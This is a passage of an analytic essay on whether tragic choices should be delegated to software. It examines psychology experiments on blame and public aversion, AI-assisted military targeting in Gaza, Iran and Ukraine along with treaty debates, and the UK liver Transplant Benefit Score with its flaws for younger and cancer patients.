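The French parents left the decision to doctors. One mother explained that a specialist had judged her son's condition with experience and competence she lacked. Her relief may have depended on trusting a person who had accepted responsibility. No group in Botti and colleagues' research had software make the decision.

Several recent experiments come closer to the question, though all of them concern advice, teamwork or supervision, and none has a machine take over a tragic choice completely. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a 100-point scale, where 50 meant equal shares. When someone followed selfish advice, observers gave the adviser about 38 points if it was human and 36 if it was an AI, leaving most of the responsibility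 with the decision-maker in both cases. They punished decision-makers equally whichever adviser they had followed.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found a similar pattern. After a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if her teammate was an AI than if it was another human. B's family might therefore blame a physician more for a choice made with a survival score than for one made with a colleague. Danaher hopes that machines will weaken the habit of blaming people for tragic outcomes, but in these two experiments participants shifted less of the responsibility to a machine than to a person.

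*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with people who had made moral decisions after learning what other people or an AI thought. Some who had heard from other people described pressure and anxiety when they disagreed. One who had read an AI's reasoning felt "that there was no one beside me" and that the decision was entirely their own. Another dismissed the AI as inferior. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common such feelings are. But a physician who felt alone in this way when using a survival score would get advice from it and very little sense of sharing the decision.

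Removing the person's options may be more effective. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised an automated system and had one, two, four or six actions to choose from. Those with only one felt less responsible than the others, but did not hold the system's developers more responsible. Their position resembles that of a symbolic decider, which suggests that she may be spared some of the weight because she cannot do otherwise. The result also gives Danaher some support, since automatic allocation leaves the physician with no action to select.

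A direct test would need at least three groups of clinicians who face the same shortage. One group would choose which patient to treat, the second would refer the choice to a committee, and the third would leave it to software. Researchers would compare the clinicians' guilt and distress over the following months. They would also have to measure these in the committee's members, because delegating to people may only shift the distress to them. If the second and third groups felt equally relieved and the committee did not suffer, the case for software over a committee would have to rest on accuracy or speed.

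### Whom the public wants to decide

In the most thorough set of experiments on public attitudes, people consistently preferred human deciders. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) asked Americans and Canadians to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make particular decisions. Life-and-death decisions while driving averaged 4.3 for a human driver and 2.8 for a computer. Parole decisions averaged 3.4 for a committee and 1.8 for a computer.

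Bigman and Gray also told participants what happened after the decision, to test whether people object to the computer only because they expect it to decide badly. In one story, a car has hit a boy named Jason, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. His parents cannot be reached, and a doctor or a computer decides to operate. For the same decision and result, participants found the computer less acceptable than the doctor, both when Jason died (1.9 versus 2.8) and when he recovered fully (2.7 versus 3.4).

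When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 picked a doctor advised by the computer, 32 picked the doctor alone and 4 picked the computer alone. Respondents may have been picturing a doctor who weighs the computer's advice and sometimes rejects it, but the drone and aircraft experiments cast doubt on whether an advised doctor would be that independent.

Bigman and Gray then varied how good the computer was. When the doctor and the computer each succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, the share choosing the computer rose to 72 per cent. Most people therefore preferred a human decision-maker by default but would accept the computer if it was sufficiently better. The other 28 per cent chose the doctor, as a strict rule reserving such decisions for humans would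 require, even though on those figures 20 more decisions in every 100 would turn out badly.

The result depended on participants comparing the two side by side. In another version, each participant read about only one decider and was told that doctors succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average. Raising that decider's success rate from 75 to 95 per cent made no significant difference to how acceptable participants found either the doctor or the computer. A ballot that set out both options might therefore change many more minds than a newspaper report that a hospital's software is 95 per cent successful.

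Jason's case is only partly tragic, because there is one patient, the question is whether a risk is worth taking, and a better predictor does help. The experiments also predate today's chatbots, which could have made people more comfortable with machines that discuss moral questions. Four newer experiments by the psychologists Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants, suggest that considerable distrust of software designed to give moral advice remains. Shryock's *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* reports that participants preferred human advisers even when the advice was identical. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that people expected the software to be more utilitarian than a human and distrusted utilitarian advisers of either kind. A survival score that only maximises the number of survivors would confirm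 that expectation.

### The kidney survey

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States for *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*. They recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and dropped the eight who answered fastest or slowest. Participants compared three kinds of AI that were equally accurate. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately but reasoned in ways that might feel foreign. The third also explained them accurately, and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

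Participants said which AI they would prefer for 16 uses, including deciding which dying patient gets a scarce ventilator and which patient gets a kidney. A clear majority preferred the AI with human-like reasoning for five uses, including medical allocation, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. Participants cared much less about how an AI reasoned when it predicted the weather.

Keswani and colleagues then asked participants to imagine running a hospital that used AI to allocate kidneys when it was short of staff. Most considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter also thought it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter thought this very desirable. When participants ranked six systems, an AI that reasoned like them, was easy to understand and let them modify its reasoning came first. An AI that reasoned like them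 but could not be modified came second, ahead of one that they could modify but that reasoned differently. They apparently valued reasoning like their own more than the power to correct it, although that power matters a great deal if someone at the hospital is to be accountable for the rule.

No option in these comparisons was a human. The survey therefore shows what kind of AI people would choose if they had to have one, and it is compatible with everything Bigman and Gray found. One participant wrote that "We should not fully rely on machines to make our decisions", but none of the multiple-choice answers expressed this view. The descriptions may also have biased the answers, because "thoughtful" and "informed" sound better than "foreign". In their written comments, many participants asked mainly for an explanation they could follow, which an AI with unfamiliar reasoning might also provide.

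Participants in the kidney question also answered as the administrator rather than as the patient. An administrator may well want a system that decides as she would, but a patient who needs a kidney has no special reason to want that unless she thinks the way the administrator does.

### Whether public aversion is a moral reason

Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* suggests that people's aversion to machines making moral decisions may be a good thing. Bigman and Gray, more cautiously, point out that people are also averse to vaccines, and that even misplaced aversions affect behaviour and policy. A health service has to plan for people who refuse vaccines, but their refusal does not show that vaccination is wrong. Likewise, if patients would avoid a hospital that allocates ventilators automatically, its managers must take that into account even if the patients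 are mistaken.

The aversion would count for more if people had a good reason for it. Participants thought that computers were less able than people to think and, especially, to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. This is some evidence that the public shares the philosophers' concern about deciders who cannot care. But when Bigman and Gray gave the computer an emotional voice and had it claim to have feelings, participants credited it with somewhat more feeling but found it hardly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may have seemed eerie, which could have cancelled the benefit. A simpler possibility is that beliefs about feeling contributed less to the aversion than the statistics implied.

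Even a correct explanation of people's aversion to AI making these choices would not make that aversion an independent argument against delegation. A survival score cannot feel, but whether that rules out using it depends on the arguments about respect and moral remainder. The number of people who accept those arguments does not affect whether they are sound.

Public opinion matters in its own right if what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, as Sparrow allowed in the case of weapons. Widespread aversion would then give a hospital a moral reason to hesitate, though the hospital would have to weigh that reason against the number of patients who would survive.

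Survey respondents also don't bear the consequences of their answers. If a hospital followed the 28 per cent who preferred the less successful doctor, about 200 more of every 1,000 decisions like Jason's would turn out badly, and the people harmed might not share the preference. It would be different if the patients themselves had accepted the risk. Researchers could ask people to imagine that they might be either A or B, show them the survival figures for both arrangements, and ask which one they would want their local hospital to use. Their answers would be much closer to consent than acceptability ratings are.

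Physicians' answers are also hard to interpret. The Cornell students who had to choose disliked it intensely, scoring 1.6 out of 9, yet they were less willing to swap roles than the students whose doctors had chosen. A physician might similarly refuse to give up tragic choices and be more distressed as a result. Her refusal could still make sense, because she may think that deciding is part of her job and that her own comfort is a poor reason to stop. A hospital that offered her automatic allocation for her well-being would then have misunderstood her, though it could still argue for the software for the patients' sake.

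## Targeting decisions in war

Armies already use software to help choose whom to kill, so recent wars offer some evidence of how meaningful human approval is outside the laboratory.

An officer considering an air strike must decide whether the target is a combatant or a military site, which is largely a question of fact. The officer must also judge whether the attack is proportionate. The laws of war forbid an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack can still be lawful when the officer who orders it knows that it will kill civilians.

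Suppose a rocket crew is working on the ground floor of a building and a family lives upstairs. If an officer orders a strike, the family will probably die. If she does not, the rockets may kill people in a nearby town. With better surveillance, she could learn how many people are at home and how soon the crew will fire, but not how many deaths would be excessive, because there is no common scale for civilian lives and military advantage. Having to judge this anyway is the tragic part of targeting, but only if the military aim is serious. Killing the family to destroy an empty lorry, for example, would be an ordinary wrong rather than a tragic choice.

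*Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) summarises Walzer's conditions for when such deaths are permissible. The attacker may foresee the deaths but must not intend them or use them as a means, the deaths must be proportionate, and the attacker must have taken due care. Due care might require the officer to wait until the family has gone out.

### Arkin's case against human soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that autonomous weapons only have to behave better than the average soldier, not perfectly. Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* explains why Arkin thought this was achievable. A robot feels no fear, hunger, fatigue or anger over a friend's death. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, whereas a soldier might have to shoot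 first.

Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted hitting a civilian or damaging property when there was no need to. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Very angry troops were about twice as likely as others to report mistreating civilians.

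These figures are a good reason to worry about frightened and angry young people at a checkpoint. They are weaker evidence about proportionality, because the survey asked about violence that served no military purpose. A calm, well-rested officer in an operations room may still accept too many civilian deaths.

In Arkin's design, the robot cannot fire unless the shot satisfies every rule in its program, including the laws of war and the orders for that mission. Howard applies this to the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The robot's program would have included the coordinates of protected buildings, and its cameras could have recognised a red cross on a roof, so it would not have fired unless a human overrode it.

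That would have been a great improvement, but whether a building is a hospital is a question of fact. To decide about the building with the rocket crew, the robot would need a figure for how many civilian deaths would be excessive, which a person would have to supply. An army could also get much of the benefit without letting the robot decide anything. Howard says Arkin's robot would warn its operator that an attack might be a war crime, and a machine that only gave advice could do the same.

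Arkin was also comparing real soldiers with a hypothetical machine. Critics doubted that sensors could tell civilians from combatants, and Howard replies that only further research can settle this and that some cases, such as recognising a red cross, are easy. This is a fair answer to anyone who says machines can never make the distinction, but an army has to choose between its soldiers and the machines it has now. Leveringhaus thinks present machines cannot reliably pick out combatants, and that armies are more likely to build weapons that target tanks, submarines or radar stations. Using such weapons would still require a judgement about proportionality, since there may be civilians near a tank.

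Leveringhaus offers a different reason for keeping a human in the decision, which is that soldiers can refuse to fire on an enemy. They have often done so, even under orders. Even when shooting someone is permissible, a soldier can take pity on him, and Leveringhaus thinks this is often better. Once an autonomous weapon has picked a target, it carries out its program, and nobody can revise the decision to kill.

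Leveringhaus concedes that enemy soldiers have no right to mercy, so saving enough lives could justify replacing the people who might show it. He also concedes that modern weapons have already made mercy less likely. NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed. He concludes only that defenders of autonomous weapons must show large humanitarian gains, so his view is a presumption in favour of human decision-makers rather than a strict rule that only humans may decide.

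Neither Arkin's survey nor Leveringhaus's argument shows how often soldiers spare people a machine would have killed. The possibility of mercy can be a reason to leave the decision to a human only if that person has a real opportunity to refuse.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of AI-assisted targeting is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which investigates the Israeli army's conduct in Gaza after the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It relies mainly on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

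By their account, a program called Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. It was trained on records of known fighters and looked for people with similar characteristics. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people.

At first officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army expected them to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

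B.'s check could not have caught the most common errors. He said most mistakes happened because a fighter had given his phone to his son, older brother or another man, any of whom would pass the check. If the software was right about 90 per cent of the list, about 3,700 people on it were not fighters. The true number may have been higher, because B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, which would have added people the software rated as less likely to be fighters.

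Moving the threshold also changed who counted as a fighter. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Whether such people are legitimate targets depends on a rule, so more accurate software could not settle it. People apparently made some of the most important decisions without noticing their importance at the time. One officer said that, entirely on his own initiative, he had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. It seemed to him a serious decision only in retrospect.

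The proportionality judgement also took the form of a rule. One source said in the first weeks officers could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and another said 15. The same limit applied to every junior fighter, whatever his importance, and nobody weighed the individual case. For some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. B. said the limit for junior fighters fell from 15 to five after a week. This made attacks much harder because officers could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army then raised the limit again.

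If this is accurate, people rather than software made the tragic choice, and they made it in advance by fixing a number. The effect of changing that number shows how much depended on it. The officer who approved a strike on a particular house had little left to judge. Automation still affected the result. Software estimated how many civilians were in each house, inaccurately according to the magazine, and a fixed limit saved time when there were so many targets to process.

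Armies set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths before they had systems like Lavender. The American general Peter Gersten said on the record in 2021 that in the war against the Islamic State group, the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. A low limit sends the hard cases to a senior person who can consider them individually, whereas hardly anyone considers them when the limit is 20 for every junior fighter. One Israeli officer called these fighters "garbage targets" because they mattered so little. If he was right, killing 20 civilians to reach one of them was an ordinary wrong rather than a tragic choice.

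B.'s testimony partly supports Arkin. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Danaher hopes machines can provide this relief, but here it may have made killing easier to accept. Distress did not reliably restrain people either. B. said that knowingly killing over 100 civilians to kill one battalion commander crossed "some red line" for him, but the strike went ahead.

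An officer who refused would have achieved little. Another source, C., said that when an attack did not go ahead, staff immediately moved on to the next target, because there were 36,000 more. Sparing one family could have meant that another was bombed instead.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike.

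The two sides may disagree partly because the statement largely describes what procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. But they directly contradict each other about whether software rated people. Some evidence on this point does not depend on the six officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a commander in Israeli military intelligence, identified as Colonel Yoav, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021, and that people "of flesh and blood" made the final decisions.

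The lecture does not show how long anyone spent on each decision in 2023. The evidence for the 20 seconds and the limits on civilian deaths is still the accounts of unnamed officers, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

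By the officers' account, B. was a symbolic decider who had neither the time nor any requirement to look at the intelligence behind a name, but the military maintains that analysts like him had a real decision to make. Records of how long each approval took and how many names the analysts rejected would help show which account is right.

### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. If a person has already picked the target, a human has still chosen whom to kill, and the operator gives up only the chance to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is long enough for a child to come into view. Leveringhaus is concerned about losing that chance, but the loss is fairly small, and jamming might have cut the operator's link with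 the drone anyway.

Ukrainian experience also suggests how far real machines fall short of Arkin's. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, which builds semi-autonomous drones. He says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Since he makes such weapons, he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. However, his estimate doesn't cover how often they mistake a civilian for a soldier, which is a different failure from missing a hidden tank.

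### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials.

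Press reports on the deadly school strike in Minab, Iran, describe a factual mistake. American intelligence had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official targeting database. Before the war, planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and proposes targets. Imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout.

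Nobody seems to have weighed the children's lives against a military aim, because the reviewers apparently did not know children were there. The school stood less than 100 yards from a real naval installation, so if the record had been correct, the planners would have had to ask whether they could attack the base at all.

Arkin's robot might have made the same mistake. It would hold fire if the target were uncertain or on a list of protected places, but here the database was wrong and nobody doubted it.

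The reviewers had two advantages over B., because there were several of them and they could have removed the target. But they had little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had only days to assess them. A single team working around the clock for three days, reviewing one target at a time, would have had just over four minutes for each, though several teams could have taken longer.

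More reviewers help only if their checks are independent. Suppose each of five people has an even chance of noticing that a supposed naval building is a school. All five will miss it about three times in 100 if they check independently, but they may do little better than one person if they all rely on the same database entry. A specialist team for preventing civilian harm might have provided an independent check, but officials said that Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one and that nobody from the team reviewed the site.

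Some staff also expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The West Point experiment did not test this form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from former military officials and other sources, most of them unnamed. He blames the people who compiled the target list, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make their mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. The two accounts are compatible, because software could have made the comparison but nobody ensured that it did. Minab therefore gives little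 reason to keep machines out of the factual part of targeting, and more reason to use them to look for grounds not to attack, a function Palantir reportedly added to Maven afterwards.

The pace of the war also bears on proportionality. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been hit by the end of the first month, or about 430 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Civilian deaths are lawful only if they are proportionate to a military advantage. A commander who counts every destroyed target as an advantage may accept deaths for strikes that achieve very little.

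Software may even have supplied the commanders' reasons. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, software both estimated the military advantage and argued that the attack was lawful. An officer could still disagree, but if she signed the justification without thinking it through, she would have few reasons of her own to give a bereaved family. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. That could be true even if they rarely used it to refuse a strike.

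### Official positions and the Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), its legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a moral red line, and says it is not something "you can fix with better technology". This argument reserves such decisions strictly for humans. Hinds also says that a commander must remain accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. This second reason is less absolute, since an army could hold a commander accountable for releasing a weapon whose behaviour she understood, though Sparrow would object if the commander could not control it.

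The Holy See takes a similar position on principle. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) objected that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Pope Leo backed the Red Cross's 2026 call for countries to draft binding rules within a year.

The United States has a more flexible standard. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. An officer might meet this standard by choosing the place and time to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. The British Brimstone missile can already work this way. Howard explains that in its autonomous mode, the pilot releases the missile,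 which then identifies and strikes a target within a fixed area. The American standard can therefore allow machines to make case decisions as long as people make the rule decisions.

Governments tried to reconcile these views in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The month before, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines.

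On the final morning, the delegates agreed to a compromise under which a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument about how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group is expected to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted the delay, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement was still possible.

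Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not have affected the practices the officers described in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. +972 Magazine says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, because an officer signed off on each strike. A ban based on Human Rights Watch's definition would therefore permit strikes that an officer approved in 20 seconds. To prohibit such strikes, governments would have to specify what the person approving a strike must know, how long she must have, and what happens if she refuses.

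Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products hours before the bombing of Iran began, but the Pentagon said it depended on Claude too heavily to stop in the middle of a war, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting.

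Anthropic's stated reason was mainly reliability. In a statement in late February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and that the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable. Enough technical progress would therefore remove his objection but not the Red Cross's.

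## Rationing and end-of-life decisions in medicine

Between March 2018 and September 2025, British surgeons transplanted nearly 2,400 livers after a formula ranked the potential recipients. No doctor compared these patients. This is probably the closest ordinary medicine has come to the automatic allocation imagined for ventilators, and the scheme has run long enough to show some of its faults.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients

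Before 2018, each region gave livers to patients according to how severe their disease was. In 2013 a working group began looking for a system that would keep deaths on the waiting list low and survival high. These aims can conflict. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains that a scheme could favour whoever is most likely to die without a liver, whoever would live longest with it, or whoever would gain the most life from it, and that a different person would come first under each rule. The working group recommended the last rule, which it called transplant benefit. A committee of specialists then wrote the detailed policy, and senior managers at NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, have the final say over it.

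NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the calculation. When a liver becomes available, software works out a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible adult:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

It estimates both quantities from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. People whose livers have suddenly failed are on a separate, more urgent list, where priority depends mainly on blood group and how long they have been registered.

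Ranking liver transplant patients by a measure of survival would nearly always put some of them last. For example, a person with unbearable itching may be unable to sleep or work but unlikely to die soon. The National Liver Offering Scheme's software chooses at random between two lists instead of converting this suffering into years of life. It has a 90 per cent chance of using the main list and a 10 per cent chance of using a second, which puts whoever has waited longest first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 491 of 4,910 livers went to the second list in this way. This seems a sensible use of a lottery, because nobody can say how much itching is as bad as a shorter life. Somebody still had to choose the odds, which reflect the proportion of new patients who have such conditions.

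The scheme is less careful about close scores. The software calculates them to five decimal places and breaks any remaining tie in favour of the lower registration number. When two patients' scores differ only in the fifth decimal place, the software always ranks the same patient first, even though the difference has no medical significance.

A surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline each offer. She can refuse a liver she thinks is too risky for her patient, but she cannot give it to another of her patients, because the offer is for a named person. Surgeons often decline offers. Half of the donors needed at least two named offers, and one patient received 34. So a person still checks that the liver suits the patient, but she never has to choose between two patients and can act solely in the interest of her own.

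The formula covers only donors who died of a brain injury. If the donor's heart had stopped, the liver usually goes to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants over the same period. Both the formula and doctors' discretion therefore apply to the same waiting list, and some patients prefer the discretion. In its statement *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a liver disease often diagnosed in early adulthood), calls this discretion a "lifeline" for patients who do badly under the formula.

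Doctors can make up for a fault in the rule for allocating livers before anyone has agreed how to correct it, which is some evidence for keeping human judgement in individual cases. But they can help one patient only by giving her a liver that another would have received, and the second patient may not know this.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

The formula should favour young people if it measures how much life each patient would gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why it often does the opposite. The formula counts only the first five years after the decision, because its developers had no data for a longer period.

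| | Patient aged 60 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years expected with a transplant, out of the next five | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Years expected without one, out of the next five | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Score | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 13 | 32 |

The older patient gets the liver, though the younger one would gain more than twice as much life. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a transplant is around 4.5 years on this measure. Scores therefore differ mainly because of how soon each patient would die without one. This means the formula mostly measures need, although the working group had chosen to prioritise benefit.

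A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. A later modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), found that the predicted benefit for some older patients who weren't ill enough to join the list exceeded that for many younger patients with very severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, says that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

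There is a case for putting the older patients first. If the 60-year-old will die within a year and the 30-year-old can wait, many people would give the first liver to the older patient and hope to find another for the younger. The invented figures show that the formula was not doing what its designers had said it would, not that this choice is wrong. Nobody could therefore debate the formula's real effect from the designers' description.

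Better data would let the formula count more than five years, but it would not settle how much those extra years should matter. In its 2015 warning, the patient group mentioned the years that young people stood to lose and the damage that long waits do to their careers and their chances of having a family. Someone has to decide whether those losses should be weighed against an older patient's more urgent need.

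The formula's treatment of cancer was more clearly a mistake. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues, The Lancet, 2023) showed that the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so having cancer moved people down the list. For roughly the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the formula.

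Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers had estimated survival separately for patients with cancer and those without, using different sets of records. If those with cancer were younger or otherwise healthier, each model could fit its own records well, and the absurd result would appear only when someone compared the predictions for the same patient with and without cancer. Experts took years to notice the problem, even though every part of the model was open to inspection. Some think the low priority had a basis. According to a reader's comment on the essay, Raj and colleagues replied in The Lancet that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

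A doctor comparing two patients at the bedside would probably not assume that cancer was prolonging one of their lives, which may be a reason to reserve case decisions for people. However, a surgeon at one hospital who saw her cancer patient passed over could not have known whether the formula was wrong or the result was chance. Attia and colleagues found the fault by running the formula on many patients, and nobody could have tested the private judgements of doctors at seven transplant centres in this way. A mistake in a national formula also does wider harm, however, because it affects everybody on the list until someone corrects it, while a mistaken doctor harms her own patients.

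The number of lives the scheme has saved is less certain. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years. In the ninety-month review, 6 to 12 per cent of patients, depending on when they joined the list, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, but suspect that some of the gain came from sharing livers nationally, which doctors could have done without this formula.

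### Answering to patients on the liver list

The Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew almost nothing about it. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal against it. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand.

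This is a worse failure than the one B's daughter faced in the imagined hospital, because people in the health service could have answered. A committee had chosen the rule and written down its reasons. But patients met only doctors who had not made the decision and could not explain it.

Meredith eventually got her answer from other software. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the 2023 critique, had built a web page with colleagues that calculates the score. Anyone can enter a patient's details, change the age and see what happens. A patient can learn this way that she would have had a better chance if she were older, without understanding the equations. She could not have run the same test on a surgeon's judgement, but the web page could not apologise to her or change the policy.

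The health service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 to correct the problem with cancer, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. A wider review, which included patients, followed in 2025. According to PSC Support's response to the draft, the review recommended a score based on need, an end to using age without adjustment, a calculator that patients can use, and an appeals process. The formula was already ranking patients largely by need, though not openly.

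The patient groups also asked for the score to include quality of life on the waiting list, so that a worse quality of life would raise a patient's priority. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The usual practice of adjusting life years for quality can instead count against disabled people, because it treats their future years as worth less. PSC Support accepts that doctors lack well-tested tools for measuring quality of life on the waiting list.

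By the end of 2025 the review was complete and the health service was preparing to act on it. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, names Ian Rowe as one of the two people in charge of this work, apparently the Rowe who co-wrote the 2023 critique. It is a good sign when an institution puts a critic of a rule in charge of it. But PSC Support complains that some changes specialists had agreed on had still not taken effect after more than five years. People responsible for a rule need the means to change it, which here includes computer systems that staff can update.

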